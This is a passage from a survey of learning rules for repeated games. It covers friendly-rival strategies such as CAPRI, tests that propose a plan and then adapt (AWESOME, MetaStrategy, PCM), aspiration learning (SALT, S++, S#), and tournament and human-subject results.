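Game theorists sort many of these strategies into partners and rivals. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, define a partner as a strategy that meets two conditions. It earns the mutual-cooperation payoff with its copy, and if an opponent's defection pushes the partner's average below that payoff, the partner keeps the opponent's average below it too. A rival never averages less than its opponent. Under the standard payoffs, every rival is also safe, because the two players together receive at least 2 points in each round and a rival gets at least half of the total on average.

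With errors that are very rare but do occur, the long-run averages are:

| Rule | Against a copy | Against a constant defector | Rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Extortion with χ = 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 | No |
| Generous tit for tat with q = 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 | No |

A friendly rival is both a partner and a rival even when players make errors. This is hard to achieve because the rule must forgive a copy's accidental defection but punish a hostile opponent's deliberate one, and the two look the same.

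Murase and Baek (2023) note in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* that one round of memory is not enough for this. To avoid falling behind a constant defector, a rule that remembers one round and doesn't use chance must defect both after being exploited and after mutual defection. Suppose two copies of such a rule are cooperating and player 1 defects by mistake. Player 2 defects in reply. If player 1 defects in that round too, they are stuck in mutual defection. If player 1 cooperates, it has been exploited, so it defects next, and the copies keep taking turns defecting like two tit-for-tat players.

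With two rounds of memory, a player can tell whether its own last move was a mistake. Yi and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies of this kind and found one they call TFT-ATFT, short for tit for tat and anti-tit-for-tat. It plays tit for tat until it notices that it has defected by mistake. It then does the opposite of the opponent's last move until mutual cooperation returns, or until the opponent defects twice in a row while TFT-ATFT cooperates.

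Murase and Baek count eight friendly rivals among the strategies with two rounds of memory. Using a supercomputer, they found about 7 trillion among the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic strategies with three rounds. They picked out one that is easy to put into words and named it CAPRI after its rules:

- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish a defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once.
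- Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

Both strategies repair a mistaken defection between copies in a few rounds:

| Round | TFT-ATFT: player that erred, copy | CAPRI: player that erred, copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, cooperates | Defects, cooperates |
| 2 | Defects, defects | Cooperates, defects |
| 3 | Cooperates, defects | Cooperates, cooperates |
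| 4 | Cooperates, cooperates | Cooperates, cooperates |

Under the standard payoffs, each TFT-ATFT player loses 4 points from an error and each CAPRI player loses 2. With either rule, the copy recovers what it lost to the error, so neither player ends up ahead.

Only the player's own mistake starts TFT-ATFT's repair sequence, so a hostile opponent can't trigger it. The opponent loses one round to the original mistake. If it then keeps defecting during the repair, it exploits TFT-ATFT twice before facing tit for tat again.

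CAPRI's quicker repair needs a third round of memory. With only two, a player could not tell whether it had just punished its opponent or defected by mistake. An opponent could exploit this by repeating a three-round cycle in which it cooperates while the player defects, then defects twice while the player cooperates. The opponent would average 2.67 per round and the player 1.33.

A friendly rival is also a best response to itself. Under the standard payoffs, two players can average at most 3 each, and a player facing a friendly rival never gets more than half the total, so it cannot beat the 3 it would get by using the same strategy. Announcing the strategy publicly gives opponents no advantage, and the same strategy works for any payoffs in which mutual cooperation is the best joint outcome and exploiting is better than being exploited.

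Friendly rivals also did well in simulated evolution. Yi and colleagues put TFT-ATFT into a population with all 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round, and it took over almost the whole population for 99.3% of the starting mixtures. CAPRI was the most common strategy across nearly all the population sizes, error rates and payoffs that Murase and Baek tried.

A friendly rival that cooperates with its own copy won't necessarily cooperate with a different friendly rival. CAPRI and TFT-ATFT, for example, fail to repair some errors when they play each other. If the TFT-ATFT player defects by mistake, CAPRI punishes it once, but TFT-ATFT defects a second time, as its own repair sequence requires. CAPRI's last rule now applies, so CAPRI keeps defecting, and TFT-ATFT cooperates twice without success before it defects again. Both then defect until another error happens to restore cooperation.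 If both err equally often, their moves imply a long-run average payoff of about 2.33 each, whereas either would get 3 with its copy. Two well-designed rules can fail to coordinate their repairs in many ways, since Murase and Baek found 839 different repair patterns among the three-round strategies that also exploit unconditional cooperators.

The theory of friendly rivals also assumes that matches are long compared with the time between errors and that players care equally about early and late rounds. In a public-goods game with n players, a friendly rival needs at least n rounds of memory, and as of 2020 nobody had found one for more than three players. Partners are easier to find. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) characterise those that respond to a fixed number of the opponent's most recent moves, and show that these partners can sustain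 cooperation in equilibrium even if the opponent remembers more.

### Competition between learning rules

A good strategy is of little use if agents don't learn to play it. McAvoy and colleagues studied learning in pairs of players that start with random one-round strategies. A selfish learner repeatedly considers a small random change to its strategy and adopts it if the new strategy would earn more against the opponent's current one. In their main example, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2. Only about 6% of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection.

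The proposed alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, mostly adopts changes that raise the total payoff when the two players' payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. Most pairs ended up cooperating if even one player learned this way, including pairs that began with both always defecting. Payoffs are equal under mutual defection, so the team learner begins to cooperate occasionally, and more often after the opponent has cooperated. Eventually cooperation becomes the selfish learner's best response, and it learns to cooperate too.

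Both goals are necessary. A learner that optimized only the total payoff ended up cooperating unconditionally with a selfish opponent that defected, and one that optimized only fairness reached equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with the more successful rule spreading through a population. The result depends on how long the learners have to adapt before their payoffs are compared. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning wins because the team learner has not yet recovered the payoff it lost by cooperating early. Beyond about 60 steps, team learning takes over even from a small initial share. In between, whichever rule is already common tends to win. Selfish learning can survive in some other games, chiefly those in which two selfish learners reach the highest total payoff, even if they divide it unfairly.

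This result supports the idea that owners who judge a rule by its eventual results have a reason to give up purely selfish learning. It is weaker evidence of resistance to defectors, since the only competitor was a selfish learner that could be led into cooperating. Against an opponent that always defects, the team learner would keep cooperating to some extent whenever payoffs were nearly equal, because this raises the total payoff. The team learner also has to know the opponent's payoffs, which another owner may want to hide.

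### Learning at different speeds

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) found that selfish learners with no concern for fairness can reach cooperation if they learn at different speeds. They simulated 2,500 agents, each described by its probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperates (p) and after the other player defects (q). Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by half a point and raises the other player's by one. In each step, every agent plays all the others and shifts p and q in the direction that raises its own average payoff fastest. Its learning rate determines the size of the shift.

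When all agents had the same learning rate, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied widely around the same average, the population moved towards generous tit for tat and nearly the highest possible joint payoff.

The difference p − q measures how strongly an opponent reciprocates. An agent that cooperates once more incurs the cost c and receives p − q times the benefit b in return, so it gains only if p − q exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 here. At the start, strategies are spread evenly and most opponents reciprocate too little, so every agent becomes less cooperative. Fast learners soon defect almost always. Slow learners are then surrounded by defectors, which gives them a strong reason to lower q but almost none to lower p, because hardly anyone cooperates with them. Those that began with a high p keep it and end up playing something close to tit for tat. If there are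 enough of them, the rest of the population begins to gain from cooperating and becomes more cooperative too.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by changing the learning rates halfway through, after forgiveness had disappeared from the population. Agents that started with different rates still reached generous tit for tat after switching to the same, sufficiently low rate, but agents that started with a shared rate still ended in defection after switching to different ones. Different rates matter because they preserve some reciprocators through the early collapse. Small random disturbances to learning can have the same effect in a population, but two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection.

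This result is discouraging for copies, because agents that run the same learning rule at the same speed fail, and the remedy relies on a large population whose members differ. The cooperation it produces is also poorly protected. The population settles at q = 1 − c/b, the limit beyond which defection would earn more than cooperation. A constant defector that joined the population would earn about half a point per round, as much as everyone else. Each agent it met would lose about a quarter of a point per round, but would lose nothing by defecting.

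## Rules that test the opponent and fall back to a safe strategy

Tit for tat and its relatives treat every opponent alike, and their designers must know in advance which action is cooperative. Other rules work out a joint plan from the payoffs and then test what kind of opponent they face. DiGiovanni and Zell call this design "propose, then adapt" and found that most algorithms that provably do well both with their copies and with some other class of players use it. The rule starts by playing its part of a plan that a copy would follow, and tracks the other player's replies. If the replies suggest a type of opponent that the designer prepared for, the rule plays a best response to that type. If its payoffs fall too low, it switches to its security strategy, which guarantees its security value (in the prisoner's dilemma, this means always defecting).

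### AWESOME

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *AWESOME*, presented the first rule that provably meets both of Bowling and Veloso's requirements in every finite repeated game. It learns a best response to stationary opponents, and in self-play it settles on a Nash equilibrium of the single round. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". The rule works as follows:

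1. Before the match, it computes an equilibrium of the single round. Every copy computes the same one, and each begins by playing its part.
2. Play runs in blocks of rounds called epochs. After each epoch, the rule compares how often each player chose each action with the equilibrium strategies. If every frequency is within a threshold of what it should be, the rule keeps its equilibrium hypothesis and carries on.
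3. If a frequency is too far off, the rule drops that hypothesis, picks one of its own actions at random and plays only that action. It now tests a stationarity hypothesis, by comparing each epoch's frequencies with those of the epoch before. It changes its action only if another would have done clearly better against the opponent's latest play.
4. If the frequencies shift by more than a second threshold, the rule forgets everything and restarts from the equilibrium.

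The rule also applies these tests to its own moves. An equilibrium strategy that involves chance will sometimes produce an unusual run of moves, which would lead a copy to drop the equilibrium hypothesis. Because the rule tests its own moves in the same way, it drops the hypothesis when its copies do.

If the epoch lengths and thresholds were fixed, random variation in play would keep triggering restarts, so the rule would never settle. The rule also could not distinguish the equilibrium from any strategy within the threshold of it. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore shrink the thresholds from one epoch to the next and lengthen the epochs fast enough that each restart has some chance of being the last, so the rule eventually stops restarting.

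In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium that two copies of AWESOME can compute is mutual defection. Both defect in every round of the first epoch, so their action frequencies match the equilibrium exactly, and no later test fails. Each copy earns 1 per round forever. AWESOME also earns only 1 per round against tit for tat.

AWESOME is not safe, because its guarantees cover only copies of itself and opponents that eventually become stationary. An opponent can exploit the random choice in the third step by cooperating for the first epoch and defecting from then on. AWESOME then drops the equilibrium hypothesis and picks cooperation with probability 1/2. If it picks cooperation, it earns 0 a round where defection would earn 1, but it switches only if the difference exceeds 16 times the next stationarity threshold (2 players × 2 actions × a payoff range of 4). It therefore keeps cooperating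 until that threshold falls below 1/16, which takes about 1.4 million rounds with the schedule that Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown used in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014). The opponent can then provoke a restart and try again, which keeps AWESOME's long-run average payoff well below its security value of 1.

Doran Chakraborty and Peter Stone published a successor, CMLeS, in 2010. It switches to the security strategy when payoffs drop, and it can also learn a best response to opponents that react to recent moves. But as DiGiovanni and Zell point out, its copies still aim for an equilibrium of the single round, so they also earn 1 each. Better protection and better tests do not raise the payoff in self-play if the copies aim for mutual defection.

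### MetaStrategy

MetaStrategy, which Powers and Shoham built in 2004 to meet their own three requirements, opens more aggressively. It takes its first move from Bully, a strategy by Michael Littman and Peter Stone. Bully assumes the opponent will adapt, so it picks whatever earns it the most once the opponent has found a best response, and then never changes.

In the game of Chicken, each player either dares or yields. If both dare, both get 0, and if both yield, both get 2. If only one dares, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The best response to a player who always dares is to yield, so Bully always dares and gets 4 against any opponent that learns.

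MetaStrategy goes through four stages. The numbers are the settings that Zawadzki and colleagues used:

1. **Opening.** It plays Bully's strategy for 10,000 rounds.
2. **Testing.** For another 80,000 rounds it continues, but whenever Bully's strategy has recently earned less than it should, there is a chance of 1 in 20,000 per round that MetaStrategy switches to a best response to the opponent's past play.
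3. **Classification.** If the opponent's action frequencies in the latest 10,000 rounds are close to those in the first 10,000, MetaStrategy treats it as stationary and plays a best response to its whole record. Otherwise, it keeps Bully's strategy if that is paying off. If neither applies, it plays a best response to the last 1,000 rounds and updates it every round.
4. **Fallback.** Whenever its average payoff since the test falls more than a small margin below the security value, it plays the security strategy for 1,000 rounds.

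The random switch in the testing stage lets copies escape a standoff. In Chicken, two copies both dare and get nothing until one switches, which takes 10,000 rounds on average. That copy then yields and gets 1, and the other usually keeps daring because doing so now gets it 4. This outcome is efficient and meets the 2004 compatibility requirement, although one owner gets four times as much as the other.

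In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent's best response is to defect, whatever Bully does. Against that response, Bully would earn 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects. Two copies of MetaStrategy both defect throughout the opening and earn the 1 point that Bully should earn, so neither has a reason to switch. Each then classifies the other as stationary and plays a best response to constant defection, which is also to defect.

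This best response is slightly generous, because MetaStrategy picks the strategy that helps the opponent most among those within 0.005 points of the best. Under the standard payoffs, this lets each copy cooperate in 0.5% of rounds, which raises both copies' average payoffs from 1 to 1.01.

### Proposing a better plan

*Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) replaces Bully with Godfather, another strategy by Littman and Stone. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security values and plays its own part of it. If the opponent doesn't play the other part, Godfather holds the opponent to its security value until it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual cooperation, so Godfather plays tit for tat.

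Powers and Shoham's version of Godfather can also randomize its moves, which lets it demand a larger share of the payoff. It could cooperate in slightly more than a third of the rounds as long as the opponent cooperates in all of them. The opponent would then average just over 1, more than it could get by defecting, and Godfather would average almost 3.67. The resulting rule, Manipulator, also learns best responses to opponents whose moves depend on the last few rounds, but is otherwise built like MetaStrategy.

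In 2007, Powers and colleagues turned the design into a kit of five modules: learn a best response, coordinate, secure the security value, signal and teach. Their first rule built from it is PCM(S), short for partition, coordinate and monitor, where the S indicates that its target class is stationary opponents. PCM(S) does not rely on copies finding a good outcome by chance. They identify themselves first and then carry out a plan that each has calculated:

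- **Signal.** Each copy plays one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another action for just as long. A stationary opponent's frequencies stay about the same, while a copy's change completely. The error bound in the 2007 paper implies that 93 rounds of each action can be enough to tell them apart with 99% probability in a two-player, two-action game.
- **Coordinate.** The copies compute the sequence of joint actions with the highest total payoff that still gives each of them at least its security value. If several sequences qualify, they start from different ones and switch at random towards whichever has the most followers.
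- **Monitor.** Each copy checks that its payoffs match the plan. If they fall short by more than a small margin, it stops treating the other player as a partner and plays its security strategy for good.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has a total of 6, a lone defection 4 and mutual defection 2. Two copies of PCM(S) therefore agree on mutual cooperation and earn 3 each. Tracing the three rules against simple opponents gives these long-run averages, rounded to whole points:

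| Rule | Against a copy | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs tit for tat | vs grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWESOME | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MetaStrategy | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PCM(S) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

AWESOME and MetaStrategy do no better here than a strategy that always defects. PCM(S) gets 3 with tit for tat even though tit for tat is outside its target class. Tit for tat repeats the signal one round late, so PCM(S) treats it as a partner and begins to cooperate, and tit for tat cooperates in return.

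PCM(S) doesn't learn how other adaptive opponents respond to it. A second version, PCM(A), has a larger target class that includes every opponent whose moves depend only on the last k rounds. It counts what the opponent does after each possible history of that length and computes a best response from the counts.

TPCM(A), where the T stands for teach, adds an opening stage in which the rule plays the Godfather strategy. If the opponent later turns out not to be a partner, TPCM(A) returns to Godfather when the teaching earned close to what it demanded, and otherwise plays its best response to the counts. It switches to the security strategy if its average payoff drops too low. Two copies may each demand the larger share during the teaching stage and punish each other for refusing, but this stage has a fixed length, and afterwards they signal and coordinate as PCM(S) does. TPCM(A) works only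 with two players.

### The GAMUT tournaments

Formal guarantees do not determine how well a rule does against the many opponents outside its target class. To measure this, the Stanford group ran round-robin tournaments on games from GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate random games from 34 basic classes, including the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and price competition between firms.

In the 2004 tournament, Powers and Shoham entered 11 strategies: MetaStrategy, six other learners and four that never adapt. Each played every other strategy and a copy of itself for 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted. MetaStrategy earned more than the other entries against every opponent except MetaStrategy. Bully earned more against MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy's own copy did, because MetaStrategy always gives in to Bully. In Chicken, MetaStrategy ends up yielding and earns 1 point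 a round, while Bully earns 4.

This habit of yielding follows from the requirement to play a best response to stationary opponents, since yielding is the best response to a player who never yields. But it also rewards stubbornness. In Chicken, an owner who knows that the other side uses MetaStrategy can expect about 2.5 a round from deploying a copy, because the copy is equally likely to end up with 4 or 1, whereas deploying Bully would earn 4. If both owners reason this way, their agents dare forever and earn nothing. The two Bully strategies finished near the bottom in self-play.

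In self-play, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, a learner that sometimes reached, by chance, outcomes with a high joint payoff that MetaStrategy never considers. In the 2005 tournament, Manipulator had the highest self-play payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, plain Godfather did better than Manipulator on average over all opponents. Powers and Shoham explain that Godfather sends a clearer message because it does not explore, and that it waits longer for the opponent to give in.

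The 2007 tournaments included games with up to four players. PCM(S) had a clear lead when all players used the same rule, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1:

| Average payoff in self-play | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM(S) | 0.496 | 0.675 | 0.559 |
| Q-learning | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 0.374 | 0.411 | 0.255 |
| Security strategy | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.023 |

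Q-learning estimates what each of its own actions earns and treats the opponent as part of the environment. GIGA-WoLF is a no-regret rule. According to Powers and colleagues, PCM(S)'s lead over such rules grew with the number of players because the other rules became less likely to reach a cooperative outcome by accident. PCM(S) was weaker when it played alone against two copies of another rule, because it had no partner and often had to fall back on its security strategy. In two-player games, TPCM(A) scored highest in nearly every class.

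These results come from the rules' own designers, who also chose the opponents. Zawadzki and colleagues ran an independent comparison of 11 algorithms on 600 games from 13 GAMUT generators. Each algorithm played every algorithm, including itself, in every game. This made 72,600 matches of 100,000 rounds, of which only the last 10,000 counted. Q-learning had the highest average score, 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly ahead of both AWESOME and MetaStrategy. A player that chose at random averaged 0.480.

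AWESOME and MetaStrategy earned less in self-play than against other opponents, while Q-learning earned more. AWESOME nearly always reached an equilibrium with its copy, so its tests were working. But it aimed for the first equilibrium the software found, which was often poor for both players.

MetaStrategy's fallback was less reliable than its guarantee suggests. It earned at least its security value in only 68% of matches against fictitious play. That figure counts any shortfall as a failure, although MetaStrategy allows small ones by design. Even so, Q-learning, which has no fallback, fell short in only 1.8% of all its matches.

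This comparison shows that AWESOME and MetaStrategy, despite their proofs, can lose to a much simpler learner over a broad range of games. It doesn't settle how good the design is, because Zawadzki and colleagues mostly used the published settings without tuning them, and they did not test Manipulator or any of the PCM rules, the ones that can propose cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What testing costs

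Testing an opponent can make it stop cooperating. PCM(S) signals by playing two different actions, and in the prisoner's dilemma one of them is defection. Grim trigger responds by defecting permanently, so PCM(S) earns 1 a round instead of the 3 it would have earned by always cooperating.

Limiting the opponent's memory does not remove the problem. Grim trigger needs to remember only the last round, because it defects again whenever it defected in that round. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that one early move can change an opponent's play long after the opponent has forgotten the move.

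Loftin and Oliehoek grant that grim trigger may seem unrealistic among cooperative partners, but they find it reasonable to expect an agent to switch to a "safety" strategy if its partner starts out strangely. The rules in this family do that, so two of them with different openings can trigger each other's fallbacks or misclassify each other. For example, MetaStrategy and PCM(S) share two designers, yet they would not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. MetaStrategy defects throughout its opening, so PCM(S) classifies it as a permanent defector and starts to defect. MetaStrategy then classifies PCM(S) as a permanent defector too.

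A defector who knows the signal of PCM(S) can also play it, wait until the rule begins to cooperate and then defect until the monitor reacts. Powers and colleagues intend the protocol to be open in this way, since a player only has to follow it to count as a partner and need not run the same program. Suppose the monitor takes m rounds to react. In each of those rounds the impostor gets 4 points instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. Afterwards it gets 1 a round, which is 2 less than an honest partner. The impostor therefore outscores an honest partner if fewer than m/2 rounds remain after PCM(S) reacts. In a long match it scores less than an honest partner, and the average loss per round to PCM(S) approaches zero. An impostor that plays many short matches against new instances of the rule could repeat the deception every time.

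A rule that falls back to playing only its security strategy gives up payoff because it stops learning about its opponent. Powers and colleagues replaced this strategy in PCM(S) with GIGA, a no-regret rule that guarantees the same minimum, and found moderate gains. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines the two approaches and shows how to exploit weak opponents with essentially no expected risk. That result is for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is no cooperation that testing the opponent could disrupt.

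All of these guarantees also need long matches. The number of rounds MetaStrategy needs grows with the cube of the required precision, so halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by eight. For PCM(S), the required number of rounds includes a factor of 10,000 when the permitted shortfall is 1%. PCM(A) has to observe the opponent after every possible history. With two players and two actions, there are 4 histories of one round, 64 of three rounds and more than a million of ten.

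In practice the wait can be much shorter. In four-player games, PCM(S) averaged 0.259 at the end of 5,000-round matches, close to the 0.272 it averaged at the end of 200,000-round matches. But even 5,000 rounds is far more than two assistants would play when negotiating the price of a used car.

AWESOME, MetaStrategy and the PCM rules assume that each player knows both players' payoffs before the first round. A copy that is wrong about the other player's payoffs may mistake an honest partner for a defector. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) relaxes this assumption by having players estimate their payoffs during play. Two copies approach the egalitarian division, and their total loss over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. One component of the algorithm also protects a player's security value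 against arbitrary opponents. But DiGiovanni and Zell note that the known methods for this setting, including rules that need only the player's own payoffs, do not guarantee a best response to other kinds of players.

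## Rules that lower their demands until both sides are satisfied

The testing rules compute a joint plan before the match, so they need to know the other player's payoffs. Aspiration learning needs no plan. The agent has a target payoff per round, called its aspiration, and repeats its action as long as that action earns at least the target. Otherwise it tries another. Either way, it then moves the target towards the payoff it just received. It needs to know its own actions and payoffs, but not that another player exists.

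Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for searching for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. According to Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), satisficing models were well established in behavioural psychology before game theorists began to study them.

### From high aspirations to cooperation

Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse this version of the rule:

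- If the last payoff was at least the aspiration α, repeat the last action. Otherwise, pick any action at random.
- After receiving a payoff r, replace α with λα + (1 − λ)r.

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0.99, a typical setting, the aspiration moves 1% of the way towards the latest payoff each round. If the aspiration stayed fixed between 1 and 3, the rule would be win-stay lose-shift, except that a dissatisfied agent picks at random instead of always switching.

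Under the standard payoffs, the outcomes that two copies accept depend on their aspirations:

| Both aspirations | Payoffs that satisfy a copy | Outcomes that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3, up to 4 | 4 | None |
| Above 1, up to 3 | 3 and 4 | Mutual cooperation |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 1, 3 and 4 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection |

Suppose both copies start with an aspiration of 4 and λ is 0.99. While the aspirations are above 3, only a lone defector can be satisfied. It keeps defecting, the exploited copy picks at random until it defects too, and then both pick at random again. The copies average 1.75 each during this phase, so their aspirations fall below 3 after about 60 rounds.

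From then on, mutual cooperation satisfies both copies, so once they both cooperate, they keep doing so. After each round of mutual defection, both have a one in four chance of cooperating in the next round, and they take 8 to 10 more rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation. Even a copy that earned nothing would take 110 rounds to lower its aspiration from 3 to 1, where it would start to accept mutual defection. By then, the two have almost certainly started cooperating.

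Two copies of the rule often fail to cooperate if their aspirations start too low. When both start at 0.5, they accept mutual defection from the first round, and they settle into it about three-quarters of the time.

Crandall and Goodrich prove that every two-player game has a range of aspirations from which copies are likely to reach an efficient or nearly efficient outcome if λ is close enough to 1. But aspirations that start at the highest payoff can miss this range. In one of their games, the row player has an action that always earns it 88. The best joint outcome requires the row player's other action, and gives the row player 100 and the column player 75. If both aspirations start at 100, the row player's falls to 88 before the column player's falls to 75. The row player then settles for 88, and the column player can get no more than 50.

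The rule also can't learn to take turns. In Shapley's game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, two players could average 50 each by alternating wins, but the copies keep picking at random and average about 33. The rule does better in Crandall and Goodrich's version of Chicken, where the total payoff is highest if both players yield. Both copies learn to yield and earn 86 each, while the other learners in the comparison usually end up with one player refusing to yield and average 75.

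### How an opponent can exploit the rule

Each update changes the aspiration by (1 − λ) times the gap between the payoff and the aspiration. Over a long match these changes must roughly cancel out, because the aspiration can't leave the range of possible payoffs. The agent's average payoff therefore equals its average aspiration, and an opponent can keep the average payoff below the agent's security value only by keeping the average aspiration below it too.

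Crandall and Goodrich describe a way to exploit the agent, which they call pumping. The opponent exploits the agent until its aspiration falls below the security value and it settles on its safe action. The opponent then lets the agent earn more for a while, which raises its aspiration until the safe action no longer satisfies it and it starts to search again. Pumping achieves little in the prisoner's dilemma when λ is close to 1. Defection always satisfies an agent whose aspiration is below 1, and a dissatisfied agent defects half the time, so its aspiration never stays far below 1 for long.

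Other games leave more room for exploitation. In one example, the agent has three actions whose payoffs depend on the opponent's choice between a and b:

| Agent's action | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| First | −9 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 1.8 | 1 |

The second action guarantees 2. If the aspiration is at 2 and the agent earns −9 twice in a row, the aspiration drops to 1.78. The third action, which earns 1.8 when the opponent plays a, can then satisfy the agent. If the agent happens to pick it while the opponent plays a, it repeats that action for as long as the opponent keeps playing a, and permanently earns 0.2 less per round than it could guarantee itself. WoLF-PHC, a learning algorithm that observed only its own payoffs, learned to exploit the agent this way in this game when λ was 0.99, but not when λ was 0.999.

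### SALT

SALT, short for "S-algorithm with learned trembles", is Crandall and Goodrich's remedy. It still needs only the agent's own payoffs:

1. Play at random for a while to find the highest payoff and the action with the best worst case.
2. Set the aspiration just above the highest payoff and follow the satisficing rule.
3. Occasionally jump to a new aspiration. Record the average payoff since the last jump, and favour aspirations that have led to high averages, more strongly as the match goes on.
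4. If the new aspiration is at or below the security value, play the safe action until the next jump.

SALT always earns at least the security value when it plays the safe action. If an opponent exploits SALT at every other aspiration, SALT earns less at those aspirations, so it eventually chooses the safe action almost every time. Crandall and Goodrich prove that SALT is secure in every game against every opponent. However, their security value is only what a single fixed action can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, that is −1, while random play guarantees an average of 0.

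The jumps also make the starting aspiration matter less. In the game with the safe 88, the row player learned to jump to about 100 and the column player to about 75, which led them to the best joint outcome.

Crandall and Goodrich also simulated populations in which the more successful of five learning rules spread. SALT took over when the populations played random games. When they played only the prisoner's dilemma, the plain satisficing rule made up 84% of the population after 1,000 generations and SALT 16%, because SALT's jumps kept slightly reducing its payoff. None of the competitors was designed to exploit a satisficing agent, so the plain rule's vulnerability to exploitation did it little harm here.

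### S++

Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, applied aspirations to whole strategies, known as experts. The resulting rule, S++, computes its experts from the payoffs before the match. In the prisoner's dilemma it has twelve:

- Four leaders each play their part of a plan and punish the opponent until deviating from the plan has not paid. The plans are mutual cooperation, taking turns exploiting each other, alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and permanent mutual defection.
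- Six followers play their part of a plan without punishing. Their plans are the same four and two in which one player defects every other round while the other always cooperates.
- One expert learns a best response to the opponent's observed behaviour.
- One expert plays the security strategy.

S++ then chooses among them as follows:

1. Give each expert a potential, the average payoff it can reasonably expect. A leader's potential is what it earns if the opponent plays a best response. A follower's is the payoff from its plan if the opponent's recent moves fit that plan, and 0 otherwise.
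2. Set the aspiration to the highest potential.
3. Consider only experts whose potential is at least the aspiration.
4. Follow one of them until some combination of the two players' moves occurs for the second time. If its average payoff met the aspiration, keep it. If not, S++ may pick again at random, and a larger shortfall makes this more likely.
5. Move the aspiration towards the average payoff received, update the potentials and return to step 3.

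Modest experts therefore become available only after the ambitious ones have fallen short. Crandall attributes most of the rule's success to this filter. An algorithm that tries every expert in turn behaves erratically at first, so its partner can't learn to cooperate with it.

S++ also has two overrides. It switches to the best-response expert when that expert is available and has the best record, and to the security strategy when its total payoff falls too far below what it would have earned from the security value. The second override makes S++ safe in the long run but gives little protection in a short match. Crandall allowed a shortfall of 100 points on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. In his prisoner's dilemma the security value is 0.2, so an opponent could exploit S++ for 500 rounds before the override took effect.

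Crandall judges rules by their disappointment, which extends policy regret to experts that learn. No rule can guarantee zero disappointment, just as no rule can play a best response to every opponent.

In a tournament against seven other algorithms, including two versions of Powers and Shoham's Manipulator, S++ had earned more after 1,000 rounds than all of them except EEE++, which uses the same filter. When Crandall gave the players inaccurate information about each other's payoffs, both Manipulators did much worse, but S++'s performance hardly changed. The Manipulators commit to one plan and try their fallbacks in order, while S++ keeps many plans available. A later study compared 25 algorithms in two-player, two-action games, using six measures of success and three match lengths. Only S++ was among the best on every measure at every length.

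### Experiments with people

S++ learns fast enough to play against people, who won't play thousands of rounds. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, recruited 58 participants, nearly all of them graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Each participant played at least 50 rounds of each of four games: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, Shapley's game and a less structured game called Chaos. They had a different partner in each game, either another participant, S++, an older reinforcement learner or a program similar to tit for tat. Participants did not know which was which, and they earned between $5 and $15 depending on their payoffs.

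Pairs of S++ copies earned more on average than pairs of people, who often failed to find a compromise. Against human partners, S++ did about as well as people did. With four games and four kinds of partner, only about 15 participants played each kind of partner in each game, so the results for single games are rough.

Although S++ earned as much as people did, it and a human partner reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds across four games. By 2018, its designers had therefore built S#, a version of S++ that can exchange messages. Before each round, the players could send messages from a fixed list. Sending a message did not reduce a player's earnings, and neither player had to act on what was said. S# used messages to propose the plan of its current expert, threaten punishment, praise its partner and announce forgiveness. When its partner proposed an acceptable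 plan, S# considered only experts that fitted the plan, and it gave less weight to messages from partners who broke their own proposals.

Three studies tested these algorithms with 220 participants in 472 repeated games. In the final study, which used three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between two people and between a person and S#. Pairs of S# copies with messages cooperated more consistently than either of those pairings. Even without messages, the copies cooperated about as often as pairs of people who could exchange them. The designers attribute the difference to the many participants who abandoned established cooperation, which nearly always cost them money, and to the sizable share who broke promises.

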